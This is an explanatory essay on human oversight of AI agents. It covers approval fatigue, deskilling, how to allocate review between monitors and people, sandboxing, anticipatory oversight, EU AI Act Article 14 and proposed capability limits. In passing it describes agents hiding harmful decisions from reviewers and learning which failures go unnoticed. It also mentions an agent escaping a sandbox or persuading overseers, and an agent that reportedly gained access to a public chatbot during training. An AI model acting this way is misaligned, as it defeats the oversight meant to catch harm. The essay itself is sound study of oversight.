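Someone using an AI agent has to watch for harm while trying to finish a task. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, usually for something harmless, and after a while the person approves without reading. Developers call this approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. To judge a step properly, the person also has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and which tools it used, but agents produce this information faster than anyone can read it. A person who can't keep up loses what psychologists call situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what it means, and is then badly placed to step in when something goes wrong.

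Deskilling, the loss of a skill from leaving it to machines, happens more slowly. A programmer who stops writing code gets worse at spotting problems in it. Experts can also rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating industrial plants can make it harder for operators to take control. Engineers automate a process because people make mistakes, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice, yet has to deal with the unusual situations that demand the most skill. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice the operator gets. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest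 investment in training their operators.

Poor oversight of AI agents may also affect later models, because developers train models partly on what people approve. A tired overseer is likely to approve a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries and plans, which give the next overseer less information to judge by. Agents might also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened in a deployed system. The risk shrinks as developers replace human ratings with AI ratings, but people then also lose a way to correct the model.

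### What researchers have measured

The clearest evidence of deskilling that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28 percent of these patients before and about 22 percent after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not measure how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes, but a doctor who overlooks more growths alone will presumably also overlook more of those that the AI misses.

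The evidence on AI agents is more about habits than decline. Mitchell and colleagues describe research by Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss something. The developers also became distant from the code, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

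Giving people more time to check may not be enough. In two studies reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people answered difficult questions on which the model was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In the other, participants could check the model's answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

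Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They found that participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy works less well as models come to know everything their overseers know. But the participants were not experts in the subjects, and the model is now old. The studies also did not follow anyone long enough to show whether oversight itself had made them worse.

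People may also learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. However, there is some evidence that people adapt. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically than new users do, but also interrupt the agents more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step, which could be a better use of their time. But interrupting more often does not necessarily mean interrupting at the right moments.

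### A day's worth of attention

Even an overseer who never got tired would run out of time. If each review takes three minutes, a person can review 160 decisions in eight hours. If 50 agents each make 40 consequential decisions a day, the person sees 8 percent of the 2,000 total. If 20 of those 2,000 are harmful and the person picks cases at random, they will see 1.6 harmful ones a day on average, and none on almost one day in five.

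The person could instead look at all 2,000 decisions, but would have about 14 seconds for each. Or the company could hire 13 people to review them all properly. That may be reasonable for a bank moving large sums, but the company would need another 12 or 13 people for every 50 agents it added. For most companies, the result will depend on how the 160 cases are selected.

| What the person reads | Harmful decisions among them, on average |
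|---|---|
| 160 decisions at random | 1.6 |
| 160 that a good monitor flags | 16 |
| 160 that the agents choose, if they leave out the harmful ones | 0 |
| All 2,000, at 14 seconds each | 20, though the person may recognise few of them |

The second row assumes an automatic monitor that flags 16 of the 20 harmful decisions along with 144 harmless ones. This makes the person ten times as useful as random review does, but four harmful decisions a day still get through unseen. If the monitor uses the same model as the agents, those four may well have something in common, because the monitor is likely to share the agents' blind spots. Whoever chooses the monitor and decides what it looks for then has more influence over safety than the person who reads the flagged cases. At Anthropic, where automated review passes about 50 cases a week to people, the people who design the filters have most of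 this influence.

The person can spend some of their time checking the monitor. Suppose that each day they read the 130 decisions it flagged and a random 30 of the 1,870 it passed. If the flagged decisions include 15 of the day's 20 harmful ones, the monitor misses five a day, and the random sample will include one of these about every 12 or 13 working days. This is slow, but it can reveal a kind of harm that the monitor wasn't designed to detect.

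The example also illustrates Bainbridge's irony. If better agents make only two harmful decisions a day, a person who reviews decisions at random will come across one about every six working days. The reviewer will have little practice at recognising harm and good reason to expect the next case to be fine.

### Leaving the small steps to agents

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy Lee accepts that step-by-step approval works badly. When Lee tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept asking to run commands whose purpose was often unclear to Lee, who soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. But Lee thinks people can leave such steps to agents and still make the important decisions.

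To make this safe, a company can limit what each agent can access. It already does this with employees, whose keys may open their own office but not their colleagues'. It can be stricter with agents, because it can create a separate copy for each task and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files the task requires. Nobody has to watch the agent work. If the result is bad, the company deletes that copy and tries again. If it looks good, people and automatic tests check it before anyone relies on it.

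Organisations already make many large decisions in a similar way. Someone writes a proposal, and other people review it before anyone carries it out. Lee expects this to continue because carrying out a large decision usually takes much longer than reviewing it. An AI system might design a factory in five minutes, but the builders will still need months or years. If construction takes 18 months, a month of review adds less than 6 percent. A chief executive who sees the design may also remember a goal that was missing from the original instructions, much as Fourati and colleagues would expect.

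This is a good reply to the worry that competition will force companies to abandon human review, at least for factories, medicines and aircraft. It is less convincing for projects that run entirely on computers, where carrying out a decision may take seconds. It also holds only if most of the harm comes from large decisions. In the example, a person who read only the 20 largest decisions of the day could spend 24 minutes on each, but would not see the other 1,980.

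A reader of Lee's essay objected that a sandbox cannot hold an agent capable of hacking its way out, and that human approval offers little protection against one that can persuade people to accept a bad plan. Lee does not expect AI that capable, so the essay's argument does not cover it. The objection to sandboxes looks stronger now than when Lee wrote in 2025. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions several security incidents that the news site TechCrunch connects to the pause. In one, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

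A more cautious approach is to require approval wherever a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Under Singapore's official framework for AI agents, organisations should set approval points for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users choose. This takes little attention if such cases are rare. Some developers would also give agents more freedom for performing well, but this requires a long record. Even after 1,000 harmless actions in a row, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 decisions a day would make about six harmful ones daily.

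### Setting the conditions beforehand

Approval points work less well when harm builds up from many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests. It might repeatedly turn down one student's requests for a meeting because each seems unimportant, until the student stops asking. No single refusal would have justified interrupting the head of the group.

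Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of their oversight before and after the agent acts. The head of the group would first write a "normative agenda", a set of rules, limits and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent would then work alone within it. Afterwards, the head of the group would review the records and the agent's reasons, and revise the agenda for next time. For example, the agenda might require the agent to ask before it declines a third request from the same student. Software can count refusals easily, so the head of the group would hardly need to think about them until the agent asked.

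The idea comes partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on people who supervise automated machinery. A supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, so Baum and colleagues shift the person's effort to planning, teaching and learning. They think this requires more explicit instructions than a human assistant would need. An assistant learns what an employer cares about from colleagues and conversation, but an agent may follow its immediate instructions perfectly and miss their broader purpose. For example, a self-driving car can brake for every pedestrian and still fail to account for its passenger's preference for safety over speed.

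The agenda can fail if it leaves something out, if the system misinterprets it, if the agent disobeys it, or if the person overlooks the problem afterwards. Baum and colleagues hold that the person must answer for the harm in all these cases, even if they were not at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. This seems fair if the person had the time and authority to set good conditions, but holding an employee responsible for an agenda they have just taken over from somebody else comes close to making them a moral crumple zone.

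The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has yet shown that people who work this way prevent more harm. It would use attention more efficiently than constant approval, but reading the records of 50 agents would still take time. Writing good conditions also requires knowledge of the work, which deskilling erodes.

### Keeping overseers alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to protect the overseer's abilities directly. They list more than a dozen ways to do this, some of which researchers have studied for decades in other settings.

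| Support | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's | Experiments with AI advice found that making people think first can reduce over-reliance, though people tend to like such systems less |
| Breaks | The overseer stops at fixed times | Laboratory studies of attention |
| Rotation | The overseer alternates between tasks, with and without AI | Studies of people monitoring automated systems, from the 1990s on |
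| Planted errors | The company adds known mistakes to see whether the overseer catches them | Airports do this with images of weapons and other threats in baggage X-rays |
| Practice without AI | The overseer regularly does the underlying work unaided | A recommendation, without a trial on people who oversee agents |
| Watching for fewer questions | Software checks whether the overseer still asks for more evidence when the stakes rise | A new proposal, not yet tested |

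This evidence gives some reason for hope, but most of it comes from short experiments or from jobs in which people look for something familiar. An airport screener knows what a gun looks like, whereas someone overseeing research agents may have to recognise a mistake that nobody has made before. Mitchell and colleagues don't test the supports together, and ask other researchers to do so.

Planted errors seem especially useful because they measure whether oversight is working. In the earlier example, a company could add eight known errors to the 160 decisions the person reads each day. Reading them would take the person 24 minutes a day and give the company 40 tests in a working week. If the person caught only 20, the company would know that about half of the harm the monitor flagged was still getting past the person. The planted errors would also give the person practice.

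The supports have drawbacks. Working one day a week without AI leaves a fifth less time for review. Records of how quickly people approve, or how many planted errors they miss, are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to punish people instead of giving them a rest. Overseers who know that the company measures their speed may also wait longer before approving without reading more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge these risks and recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking and barring anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it. Companies have a reason to resist such rules, since most of them adopt agents to get more work out of fewer people.

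### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
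- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control and asylum uses where the law treats it as disproportionate.

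None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives starting dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers set these dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

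Article 14 addresses many of the problems that Mitchell and colleagues describe and, unusually for a law, names a psychological bias. But awareness of a bias does not remove it. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and still became more confident in its wrong answers. The article also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, and does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A company could give its overseer all five abilities on paper but only 14 seconds per decision. The law calls for effective oversight, so a court or regulator might find this inadequate, but companies won't know until there are standards or rulings. Many of the agents that carry out research will probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

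### Limits on how capable AI may become

If people cannot keep up with AI, another option is to limit how far ahead it gets. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter AI may become than people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This differs from the transitional view, which holds that people could safely step back once AI became reliable enough.

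They also want common rules because caution puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's pause in September came at what they call a "real competitive cost", and they did not know whether other companies were following similar standards. A shared limit would reduce the advantage a company gains by skipping the precautions.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

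exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. With a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI describes the measure as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other tests.

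The measure comes from a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help produce major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than researchers can improve monitoring. Developers would commit to staying below a limit until they reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The essay does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

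Perplexity has weaknesses as a basis for such an agreement. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but the scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

A limit on perplexity might also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A company's models could then stay within the limit while its agents became much better at long projects, where people already find them hardest to oversee.

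Even a good measure would solve only part of the problem. A limit on capability might keep each decision simple enough for a person to understand, but 50 agents below the limit could still make 2,000 decisions a day. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor their models. That could help if the test covers both how many agents one person has to oversee and how well software can read a single model's reasoning. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
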